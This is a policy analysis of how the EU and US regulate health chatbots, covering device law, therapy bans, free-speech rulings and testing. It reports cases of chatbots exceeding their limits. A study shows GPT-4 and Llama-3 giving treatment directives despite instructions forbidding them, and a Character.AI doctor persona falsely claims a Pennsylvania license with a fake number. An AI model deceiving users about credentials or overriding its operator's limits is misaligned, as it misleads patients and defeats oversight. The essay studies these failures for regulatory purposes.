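Article 25 of the Act moves responsibility to whoever changes a system's purpose. A business that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of that high-risk system, as does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. For example, a recruitment agency that sets up a general chatbot to score applicants must meet the high-risk requirements.

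This rule improves on supplement law, which has no close equivalent, because it depends on how a product is actually used. A shop that sells an herbal capsule as a treatment for depression may itself break American law, but it doesn't take on the manufacturer's safety duties.

The agency may struggle with its new duties, however, because it didn't train the model and can't easily find out how the model treats older applicants or foreign names. Article 25(2) therefore requires the original developer to cooperate. The Omnibus specified that this can include providing technical documents, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures. It also made breaches punishable by fines.

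But the developer escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious developer has an obvious reason to specify this, and the agency may then be responsible for a model it cannot properly examine. In principle the agency should choose another supplier, but some businesses will probably use the chatbot anyway without realizing that they have become providers.

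Article 25 also does little when the person who changes the purpose is a patient. The Act's duties for users do not apply to someone using AI for purely personal reasons, and it would be unreasonable to require technical documentation from a patient who asks a chatbot about his chest pain. If the developer has successfully excluded medical use, nobody takes on the high-risk duties for that conversation. Article 25 was not designed for this situation, even though it is how people most often use chatbots for health advice.

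Supervision may be stronger. The Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which should include the best-known chatbots. The office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. But national authorities still supervise medical devices and other products under Annex I, so officials may have to decide whether a health chatbot is a medical device before they know who supervises it.

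### Language models as medical devices

A company that accepts that its product is medical still has to define what the product is for. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt examine how the Medical Device Regulation applies to language models that a company has adapted for medicine. Under the regulation, a manufacturer states its product's intended use, estimates the risks of that use, reduces them, and monitors the product after sale. They call this "forward-walking" because each step depends on the one before.

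Their example is an imaginary tool that reads chest X-rays and patient notes to help family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. Its maker intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, not for emergencies. One doctor asks it to report on signs of cancer. Another asks it to examine an X-ray and rule out a lung abscess. Conventional software that only detects cancer could not accept the second question, but a language model will probably answer it. The doctors are now using the tool for lung disease in general, although its maker assessed the risks only for cancer.

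Correcting errors can make this worse. Suppose reviewers find that the model invents symptoms of pneumonia and then wrongly diagnoses empyema, a collection of pus around the lung, so the manufacturer adds more examples of empyema to the training data. The model may get slightly better at recognizing a condition outside its intended use, but it can still invent symptoms, including those of lung cancer.

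Onitiu and colleagues recommend "walking backward". The manufacturer would first find out what the model can do, which questions doctors are likely to ask, and how their wording affects the answers. It would then work out which errors it can reduce and which will remain, and define the intended use based on the results. It might restrict the tool to certain questions, and it would keep monitoring the answers after sale. They see this as adding to the present rules, not replacing them.

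The paper is conceptual and includes no model tests or observations of doctors, so it cannot show how often doctors would stray from the stated use. A defender of the current rules could reply that manufacturers must already consider foreseeable misuse, and that asking a cancer tool about an abscess is a good example. That reply works better for software with a few fixed functions, because a manufacturer can't list every misuse in advance when doctors can type any question.

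Their order of work is better for a general-purpose model because the company has to learn something about the product before describing it. An intended purpose based on tests would also be harder to choose merely for its legal effect. The main obstacle, which Onitiu and colleagues acknowledge, is that a device maker often builds on someone else's model and needs technical information from that model's developer. Article 25(4) of the AI Act will require the two companies to agree in writing on what information and access the developer provides, but it does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

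## Where AI differs from a supplement

Some specialists in mental health technology compare chatbots with supplements. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 experts in technology, ethics, policy and clinical care about language-model tools that people use without a clinician, such as ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. The researchers interviewed 18 of the experts, read more than 100 US policy documents, including DSHEA, and then discussed their tentative findings with some of those 18 and the other six. They chose not to interview users, so the study describes what specialists expect of a responsible product but does not examine how people understand one.

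### Four kinds of well-being tool

The first interviews produced little agreement, and some health policy experts didn't see why they were being asked about chatbots. But everyone accepted that some tools resemble supplements and others resemble over-the-counter drugs. Cooper and colleagues added two comparisons with services, because a chatbot interacts with its user and can deliver a good method badly.

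| The tool is like… | What it offers | Risks the experts ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| A nutritional supplement | General improvement for healthy people, with little or no guarantee | Replacing clinical care, replacing friends and self-care, giving a falsely rosy picture of mental illness |
| A yoga instructor | Guided practice for healthy people, with little or no guarantee | The same |
| An over-the-counter drug | Guaranteed relief for people with a specific condition | Danger to users, failure to work, unequal access |
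| A primary care provider | Guaranteed relief for a specific condition, or an effective referral | The same as for a drug |

For a supplement-like tool, the experts worried less about whether it works than about who uses it. A mindfulness chatbot that does nothing for a healthy person wastes her time. The chatbot is much more dangerous if someone uses it when he should be seeing a psychiatrist, or if it worsens the obsessive thinking of a user with an undiagnosed disorder. The FDA had the same concern about cholesterol claims in 2000. Several industry experts pointed out that turning such users away can cost a company money.

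The experts also wanted developers to name a tool's "active ingredient", meaning the proven mechanism by which it is supposed to help, such as cognitive behavioral therapy. None of them considered a tool without one responsibly designed. The paper's example of such a tool is ordinary ChatGPT when people use it to relax.

The FDA does not require supplements to contain proven active ingredients. Cooper and colleagues say that it does, and they urge AI developers to adopt this and other supplement requirements as a minimum. Hardly any of the human studies that supplement companies sent the Inspector General had tested the product on sale. A chatbot built on a proven therapy would already have better evidence behind it than many supplements.

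The four models also overlap, which is understandable because a chatbot is a product that works like a service. The paper treats a chatbot that offers cognitive behavioral therapy without guaranteeing its delivery as a supplement in one place and as a yoga instructor in another.

#### Where the experts disagreed

Most of the experts from medicine, health policy and health technology would accept a tool that helped many people but endangered the lives of a few, as long as the company explained the risk. A psychiatric nurse practitioner compared such a tool with lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and possibly fatal skin reaction in about one in 1,000 people who take it. Most of the experts in ethics and design had strong reservations. One asked whether society should dismiss a teenager's suicide because a chatbot is fine for most people.

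The comparison with lamotrigine supports the case for chatbots less than it seems to. The FDA approved the drug after trials had measured its effects, and clinicians can warn patients about the rash it can cause. Hardly any chatbots have comparable figures for their benefits or dangers.

The experts also disagreed about whether a supplement-like tool can be responsible at all. One saw nothing wrong with an ineffective tool unless it harmed someone, while others thought limited usefulness was enough to disqualify it. A digital health professor considered using tobacco-style warnings to put people off, but doubted they would work, because people eat Oreos with the nutrition label in front of them. The experiments on disclaimers support that doubt. They also weaken the view, held by most of the experts, that fully informed adults are responsible for misusing a tool.

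Cooper and colleagues acknowledge a problem that their four models don't solve. People may use the same tool to make small talk one moment and to disclose thoughts of self-harm the next.

### Comparing the features

A capsule stays in the category its seller chose unless the seller makes a new claim or other evidence of its intended use emerges. But a chatbot can start doing something that belongs in another category while a person is using it. The table lists this and other differences.

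| Feature | Supplement | Chatbot | Effect on a claims-based line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | One label for every buyer | New answers for each user | Weakens it |
| User's condition | The seller rarely learns it | The user often types it in | Weakens it, but lets the developer respond |
| Amount used | A serving size on the label | No obvious limit | Weakens it |
| Changes after sale | A new batch with a new formula | An update that users may not notice | Weakens it, but speeds up corrections |
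| Unadvertised uses | Limited by what the ingredients do | Almost anything a user can ask | Weakens it |
| Records of use | Complaints, if customers make them | Often whole conversations | Helps officials enforce it |

#### Answers that cross the line

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 within their legal category. Under the FDA guidance of the time, software that advised doctors could avoid the device rules if it gave general recommendations that a doctor could check, but not if it gave a specific directive. The guidance treated software for emergencies as a device because doctors would not have time to check its recommendations.

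The researchers told each model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorized it, and that it must not give specific diagnoses or treatment directives. They asked it about preventive care, then about a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose, and then added a plea from an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times per model, then repeated all the runs with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance in the instructions. The table shows how often the models gave device-like answers anyway.

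| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The preventive care figures are for final answers. Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer and then replaced it with a refusal.

The samples are small (52% is 13 answers out of 25), and both models are now old. Newer models may follow such instructions better, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. But the experiment shows that a developer cannot assume a model will stay in a legal category just because someone has described the category to it.

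Staying in its legal category doesn't always make a model safer. GPT-4 broke the rules by recommending naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, but a model that withheld this advice to protect its legal status could let someone die. Weissman and colleagues point out that the FDA has no category for software that helps bystanders, although giving naloxone and performing CPR are established roles for bystanders.

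The researchers judged every suggestion clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept. Their list of Llama-3's recommendations includes aspirin for an opioid overdose, where it would do nothing useful, and for a stroke, where it can make bleeding worse. Classifying an answer as device-like therefore doesn't show whether it is good advice.

Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* says that tools like these would probably be devices if companies marketed them for clinical decisions. The tools would give the same answers however they were marketed. An FDA official who reads a supplement's labeling sees nearly all the information that comes with the product, but a chatbot's app store page reveals very little about the answers an intern will get from it.

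The FDA could try to treat a chatbot's answers as the company's own claims, since the company's software generated them. A rule based on claims would then cover some of those answers. But the agency developed its approach to intended use around labels, advertisements and sales staff, and a company can reasonably object that it never saw or approved a particular answer.

#### Personalization

Supplement sellers can avoid a disease claim by not mentioning the customer's condition, but a chatbot's user can mention it herself. If she writes that she takes insulin and asks what to do about a high blood sugar reading, the answer will concern diabetes even if the company has never mentioned the disease. Martin and Peile relied partly on this kind of tailoring to the user to argue that ChatGPT Health is a device.

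Tailored advice may also be more persuasive than a label. A Florida pastor sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If the allegations are true, the chatbot adapted its manner to the man it was advising, which a supplement label cannot do.

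But personalization also takes away one of the seller's excuses. A company selling memory pills can't ask whether a buyer is in the early stages of dementia, but a chatbot can ask and send her to a doctor. The clinicians in Cooper and colleagues' study wanted tools to do much more of this. One suggested looking for extreme behavior in three to five interactions in a row, even if they were spread over a day. Others said that asking about suicidal thoughts was not enough, and called for a proper assessment of suicide risk and a guaranteed referral.

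AI developers can also track overuse more closely than supplement sellers can. A label can state a serving size, but the seller doesn't know whether anyone follows it. A chatbot has no natural serving size. Cooper and colleagues cite a trial in which people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and socialized less, but this correlation doesn't prove harm, since lonely people may use it more. Still, OpenAI can see how long a conversation lasts, and ChatGPT already suggests breaks during long ones.

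#### Updates and unadvertised uses

A developer can replace the model behind a wellness chatbot without changing the product's description. If the software is a medical device, European and British rules require the company to assess and validate changes, and the FDA can authorize a limited set of future updates in advance, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. A company that keeps its product out of the device category avoids these controls, so its users may be relying on a model that nobody has tested for their purpose.

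If a developer discovers that its chatbot gives dangerous advice about chest pain, it can release an update that corrects the fault for every user of its service at once, whereas recalled capsules can sit in bathroom cabinets for years. Officials can therefore fairly expect AI companies to correct problems faster than supplement companies do.

Unadvertised uses are harder to control in AI than in supplements. In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) note that language models, unlike older medical software, are trained on large, varied and nonspecific data. A developer may therefore build a model that can discuss lung cancer without intending to make a medical product. Supplements have unadvertised uses too, as berberine did, but their ingredients limit what they can do.

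Classifying products by their advertised claims works best when the advertising reflects how people use them, which it often doesn't for general-purpose AI models. Many people use ChatGPT for health questions every week. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026 and noted that widely available models were neither designed nor regulated for health care, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

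#### Records of use

Metabolife's records of customer calls were valuable because supplement companies seldom have such detailed evidence of what happens to their buyers. Online chatbot operators, by contrast, often have records of what people asked and exactly what the software answered. Officials with the power to demand documents could sample these records to find out how often a "wellness" product gives a diagnosis. The company could do the same count itself before anyone complained.

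One of the better arguments for drawing the line by a product's claims was that officials can check claims more easily than they can check products. That argument is much weaker for chatbots, because officials can start checking one without the company's records. Weissman and colleagues used ordinary chat windows and a list of questions, while finding out whether a capsule improves memory takes a clinical trial.

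Records have limits, though. People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts and marital problems, and they might stop if they expected officials to read the conversations. Counts from de-identified samples would reduce this risk but not remove it. A developer also gets no record when someone runs a downloadable model on their own computer.

Storing a conversation also doesn't mean that anyone at the company understood it. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That may be a fair answer about one user, but it would be a poor one about a pattern across many users, because a company that can count how many people ask about their health can also study what its model tells them.

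### Whether AI output is protected speech

A rule based on a chatbot's answers may face a First Amendment objection that a rule about capsules doesn't, if the answers are protected speech. In *Whitaker*, the FDA could say that it was regulating the sale of saw palmetto and using the label only as evidence. A chatbot company sells the answers themselves, so there is no separate product to regulate.

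#### The arguments

Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, maintains that AI output is speech and not conduct. He gave three reasons at a panel discussion in a House of Representatives office building in September, according to the transcript from NetCaucus (2026):

- Listeners have a right to receive information even when its source has no rights. Aristotle has none, but Americans have a right to read him.
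- The government cannot get around free speech by attacking its tools, for example by taxing a newspaper's ink and paper.
- Developers make expressive choices when they design a model, such as how strongly it disagrees with a user who is wrong.

Barthold works for NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, but the argument about listeners doesn't depend on sympathy for those companies. Without some First Amendment protection, a state could ban chatbots from explaining a policy its governor disliked. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that users have significant rights but stressed that the First Amendment has never been absolute. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought some of what developers do is expressive and much of it isn't.

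Iorio's position is the most convincing for health products. A patient has an interest in receiving the number on her glucose meter, yet the FDA can require the manufacturer to show the number is accurate. Requiring similar evidence from the developer of a chatbot sold to interpret symptoms wouldn't favor any viewpoint. A flat ban on discussing a treatment would be much harder to defend, and under *Pearson* a court might ask why the government had not tried a disclaimer first.

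#### The rulings so far

The best-known ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after using the company's chatbot. The company compared its characters with those in video games, which receive First Amendment protection. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains.

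That article's headline goes further than the judge, who left the question open. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, complains that she performed "only a cursory analysis". The complaint is reasonable because companies and regulators need an answer, but judges often postpone hard questions until they know more facts.

In a more recent case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026. The law forbids companies to let users generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photo doesn't show. xAI argued that the law violates the First Amendment. In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it because xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

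On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. The order does not address whether AI output is speech.

Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the appeal to matter because the law imposes strict liability, under which a company can be liable for an image it neither intended nor knew about. The court may decide what state of mind the First Amendment requires. If the court requires knowledge or intent, states will find it harder to hold developers responsible for output alone, and what a company meant its product to do will matter more. The EU's ban on similar images is a middle course because it excuses providers that have adequate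 safeguards.

In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's limits on personalized social media feeds, which TikTok, Meta and Google had challenged on free speech grounds (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticized the court for treating recommending speech as unprotected. A chatbot composes its answers instead of choosing among other people's posts, so its developer would have a stronger claim to be speaking than a company that ranks videos.

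The dispute has also come up in cases about violence. A widow whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Officials can avoid much of this uncertainty by suing over what a company says about its product, because misleading advertising has no constitutional protection. Texas sued OpenAI under state consumer protection laws in October 2026, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes the case as being about the company's safety claims. But the state also alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice, and OpenAI will probably defend those answers as speech. Free speech law therefore gives officials a reason to focus on marketing, even though a chatbot's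 answers show much more about its behavior than its marketing does.

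## Lines drawn by function, actual use or tested behaviour

Regulators can classify a chatbot by what it does, whether it is doing a licensed professional's job, what people use it for, or how it responds in a test. Each approach catches some products that a rule based on marketing claims misses, but several still depend partly on what the company says.

### Function: a chatbot for stroke survivors

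*Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) examines how small design choices could change a chatbot's status under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. In its scenario, stroke survivors receive a chatbot when they leave the hospital. The chatbot answers health questions, encourages them to follow medical advice, and collects questionnaires about their recovery.

Two specialists in human-computer interaction wrote ten design questions and predicted how the law would treat different answers to each. Four legal scholars corrected the predictions over three rounds, and a stroke clinician checked the result. The table lists seven of the ten questions.

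| Design choice | Less likely to be a device | More likely to be a device |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Tells the general public that a daily walk improves well-being | Tells stroke survivors that a daily walk helps them recover movement |
| Role | Lists common symptoms of a stroke | Judges whether the user's own symptoms suggest a stroke |
| Directness | Repeats the time for a medicine from the user's records | Tells the user that he has the time wrong |
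| Unprompted advice | Shows everyone the same tip of the day | Predicts that a user needs a refill |
| Details the user volunteers | Ignores them | Uses them to tailor its advice |
| Recovery questionnaires | Sends answers to a research registry | Interprets the answers for the patient |
| Signs of self-harm | Shows a standard message about a crisis line | Alerts a clinician automatically |

The FDA's two axes, independence and potential harm, would probably rank most of these answers in a similar order. But the walking advice is the same in both columns, and only the audience and the stated benefit differ. Marsfeldt and colleagues also expect that a chatbot would be a device if a hospital provided it as part of follow-up care, while an identical one in an app store might not be. So where the EU draws the line still depends heavily on intended purpose.

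The suggestion that a chatbot marketed as an "AI doctor" might escape the medical device rules if it only gives general information understates how far those rules reach. EU law takes a product's intended purpose partly from its sales materials, and a developer would struggle to argue that a product with that name has no medical purpose.

The remaining three choices matter less for device status. Where the chatbot gets its information doesn't decide whether it is a device. How it generates answers affects how hard it is to prove the product safe, and scripted replies are the easiest to check. Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that retrieves answers from a controlled set of documents, has been certified in the second-highest risk class. The last choice is how strongly the chatbot pressures users. A reminder to exercise is fine, but telling a patient that he is failing his family could breach the AI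 Act's ban on manipulation.

A function-based line can also reward worse design. Suppose a user says he takes a blood thinner and asks whether he can drink wine. A reply that accounts for the drug could prevent a dangerous bleed, but it would help make the chatbot a medical device. The developer can stay outside the device rules by making the chatbot ignore the drug.

Marsfeldt and colleagues warn that regulators may disagree with these predictions. They also discuss putting the medical functions in a separate, certified module so the rest of the chatbot stays unregulated, but doubt this would work if the company sold both parts as one product.

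### Role: therapy bans and professional titles

Some states reserve certain jobs for licensed people, whatever technology is involved. Illinois did this for therapy in August 2025. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, only a licensed professional may provide or advertise services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

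A literal reading of "improve" could cover a chatbot that cheers people up. But the Act exempts public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", so the seller's description matters again. The Act doesn't specify whether a chatbot that replies to one person's problems counts as self-help material.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has one rule about claims and another about function. A company may not say or imply that its AI can provide professional mental health care. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as such care if a person provided it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. The bill's self-help exception protects advertisements for self-help products, but it doesn't clearly exempt the products themselves from the second rule.

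The words "specifically programmed" probably favor the largest developers. A general-purpose model can hold something close to a therapy session even if no one programmed it to, while regulators can easily act against a small company that adds exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. According to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, the maker of Ash blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clearer requirements. Those users can still describe the same problems to a general chatbot.

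The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that residents could lose safe and effective treatment. Nobody yet knows how many of these products are safe and effective, but it is a real defect that neither state's law lets a company offer AI therapy by proving that it works. Drug law lets a company sell an antidepressant that way. In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), Illinois's regulator, IDFPR, presented the ban as protecting therapists' jobs as well as patients.

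*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois relies on complaints to find violations, so it may miss a chatbot that gives users bad advice but leaves them satisfied.

Utah has tried the opposite approach with prescriptions. In January 2026 it gave the company Doctronic a temporary exception from state law so that its chatbot could evaluate patients and renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs (Payne 2026, *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*). In April the state's medical licensing board asked for the program to stop, but the state refused, saying that doctors oversee the renewals in the first phase. Such an exception can produce evidence that a ban would not, but it doesn't exempt Doctronic from federal device law.

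#### California's rule on titles

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) is narrower. It forbids the use, in an AI product's "advertising or functionality", of terms that falsely imply a health care license. "Functionality" covers what the chatbot says in conversation. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

The rule could apply to many chatbots. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey of 1,055 customized health chatbots in which 59% took the role of a medical expert, some with "Doctor" or "Therapist" in their names. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* says that investigators may examine chatbots themselves and that the board may issue citations or cease-and-desist letters. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists an enforcement code among the board's preparations, but neither document reports a case.

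A developer can easily comply by dropping the title while the chatbot gives the same advice. In September 2026, California lawmakers were considering a further bill that would bar AI from practicing psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*).

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Payne also describes the main 2026 court case over a chatbot posing as a doctor. On May 1, Pennsylvania's Department of State and its medical board sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create chatbot characters. The department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a test in which a state investigator searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

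The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot, Emilie, mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to have a Pennsylvania license and gave a false number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

The state wants a court to stop what it calls the unlicensed practice of medicine. Character Technologies replies that the characters are fictional and created by users, and that every chat includes a prominent disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that someone who knows a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

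That argument is weaker here than it might be against an injured user seeking compensation, because the Pennsylvania statute lets the medical board seek an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. The company's point about user-created characters is better, since it can't review millions of them by hand. But its software still generated the character's replies, and the company could block a claim as specific as a medical license number.

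New York's bill on chatbots that pose as professionals would stop operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. The amended version, which the state Senate passed in May, would no longer let users sue, so enforcement would depend on the attorney general. The Assembly had not acted on it by June.

Pennsylvania was still seeking a preliminary injunction in June, and the case may never settle whether the disclaimer is a defense. On October 12 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, partly blaming potential litigation liabilities and "regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It owed more than $50 million and planned an auction with an opening bid of $20 million from Disney (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Bankruptcy usually pauses lawsuits against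 a company, but governments enforcing their regulatory laws are exempt, so Pennsylvania may be able to continue.

Forty attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, have asked for safeguards in any sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy. They point out that a buyer could reverse the limits the company voluntarily placed on minors (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A buyer could likewise reverse any safe behavior that a developer has no legal duty to keep.

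### Actual use

A state can also make a company's duties depend on what users type. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counted twelve laws, in eleven states, that require companion chatbots to make crisis referrals and disclose that they are AI. The list comes from an app maker but relies on the official texts. Once such a law covers a product, a company can't avoid a crisis referral by calling the conversation entertainment.

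A broader rule could require a company to sample its conversations and take on medical duties once health use passed a threshold, but the threshold would be difficult to choose. Well under 1% of ChatGPT's users talk to it about suicide, so a 1% threshold would miss them despite their large number. The same threshold would catch an app with 1,000 users if 20 of them mentioned suicide. A threshold set as a fixed number of such users would cover ChatGPT but exempt small apps that attract very ill people.

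Companies might also respond by keeping fewer records. A rule could require them to keep a sample, but that would mean storing some very private conversations that they might otherwise delete.

A duty to respond can also change a product's legal category. Marsfeldt and colleagues consider a chatbot that collects recovery questionnaires, including one that asks about thoughts of self-harm. When patients mailed these forms back, nobody expected an immediate reply, but a chatbot can respond at once. Showing a crisis line number probably doesn't make it a medical device. If it alerts a clinician, it is probably in the second-highest risk class, and if it counsels the patient itself, it may be in the highest.

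A company therefore has a reason to show the number even when an alert might save a life. But an alert takes the decision to seek help away from the patient, and people who know about it may hide suicidal thoughts.

### Tested behavior

The most direct method is to test whether a product stays within its declared limits. If a company says its chatbot doesn't diagnose, testers can describe symptoms, press for a diagnosis, and count how often they get one. Pennsylvania's investigator did an informal version of this in a single conversation.

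Reporters can also test how chatbots behave. For *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, White (2026) started from a list of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and obtained false Pennsylvania medical license numbers on five services: Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. The problem therefore went beyond the company Pennsylvania sued. White chose doctor characters, or created them where necessary, and asked for the numbers, so his results don't show how often ordinary users see such claims.

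A formal test would need to count unnecessary refusals as well as forbidden answers, as the FDA has proposed for devices. It would also need many conversations. A chatbot that passes all 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. For a product with 100,000 similar conversations a week, that could mean 1,000 weekly failures.

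Testers would have to keep some of the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them, and repeat the test after significant updates. Deciding what counts as a failure is harder. A tester can't tell from the words "not medical advice" whether the chatbot may explain a blood test, and a company that writes its own limits has an incentive to make them vague. Officials would need to define the most important limits themselves.

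Test results could also be useful under existing law. Marsfeldt and colleagues think that a few odd answers would not change a chatbot's status in the EU, but that repeated ones could lead regulators to conclude that the company had misdescribed it. Repeated failures in a well-designed test would be good evidence of misdescription.

### Registers, audits and deception law

A public register helps officials find products, but the FDA's supplement notices can't be searched and the AI Act's register has gaps. An audit goes further because someone outside the company examines the evidence. In the EU, makers of software in the lowest class of medical device certify it themselves, while an outside body must review software in the three higher classes.

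That review is expensive, and a substantial change usually requires another one. Marsfeldt and colleagues suggest that companies start with low-risk functions and add riskier ones later. This would help a small company earn money and learn from patients before it pays for a full review. But a language model's answers can change even if the company adds no new functions, and an auditor who checks only the company's documents could miss the change.

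Deception law burdens companies less in advance. By mid-2026 the FTC had issued compulsory orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions, according to Steptoe. The FTC can use such orders to obtain records that a company would not publish, without first proving that anyone broke the law. But a deception case requires a misleading statement or omission, whereas a private lawsuit can also challenge the product's design. About a dozen private lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental health harms are now in a single proceeding in San Francisco, but they were filed after the harm had occurred.

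### A sleep and mood coach

Suppose a company with five employees sells a "sleep and mood coach" that runs on another developer's language model. On its app store page, the company promises "better nights and brighter days" and says the product does not diagnose or treat any condition. Each evening the coach asks how the user is feeling, stores the answer, and suggests routines and breathing exercises.

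The coach has 10,000 users. In one month, 900 mention depression or insomnia, 250 ask about changing a medication, and 30 mention suicidal thoughts. The company also runs 300 test conversations. The coach gives a crisis referral in all 50 about suicide but suggests a new dose in 9 of the 100 about medication. It handles the other 150, about ordinary sleep problems, well.

| Test | Likely result | Reason |
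|---|---|---|
| FDA wellness policy | Wellness product | The company mentions sleep and mood but no disease |
| EU device law | Probably a device | The coach tailors its advice to users' depression |
| Illinois therapy ban | Unclear | It aims to improve mood but doesn't purport to be therapy |
| Nevada therapy ban | Unclear | Its exercises might count as professional care |
| California title rule | Passes | "Coach" doesn't imply a health care license |
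| Actual use | Needs a crisis procedure | Thirty users mentioned suicidal thoughts |
| Tested behavior | Fails | It suggested a new dose in 9% of medication conversations |
| Deception law | Depends on the evidence | The company must be able to support its promises |

The coach passes the tests that depend most on wording, even though it sometimes gives dangerous advice about medication. The 250 questions about medication would be a warning sign, but only the test conversations show what the coach tells people.

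The company could improve its position under EU device law by making the coach ignore any illness a user mentions, but that could make the coach more dangerous. One common treatment for insomnia limits time in bed, and losing sleep can trigger mania in someone with bipolar disorder. A coach that remembers the diagnosis can avoid suggesting that treatment.

The company could fix the medication problem by refusing to discuss drugs, but users would lose useful advice. A user who plans to stop an antidepressant tonight should hear that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and that she should call her doctor or pharmacist first. A good test would pass an answer with this advice and fail a bare refusal.

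Testing can be affordable for a small company. If two clinicians each read all 300 conversations at five minutes apiece, they would need 50 hours in total. At $150 an hour, that is $7,500, less than the $11,423 annual registration fee that Reason reported for a device company. Writing the test would add to the cost, and the company would have to pay again after major updates, but small developers could share a set of questions. A therapy ban could cost the company far more, because it could not return to Illinois or Nevada even with good test results.

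Testing is also harder to evade than the other approaches, provided that testers use the public version and keep their questions secret. A company can quickly rewrite an app store page or stop keeping logs, but it can't easily make a chatbot behave better for testers it can't tell apart from other users.

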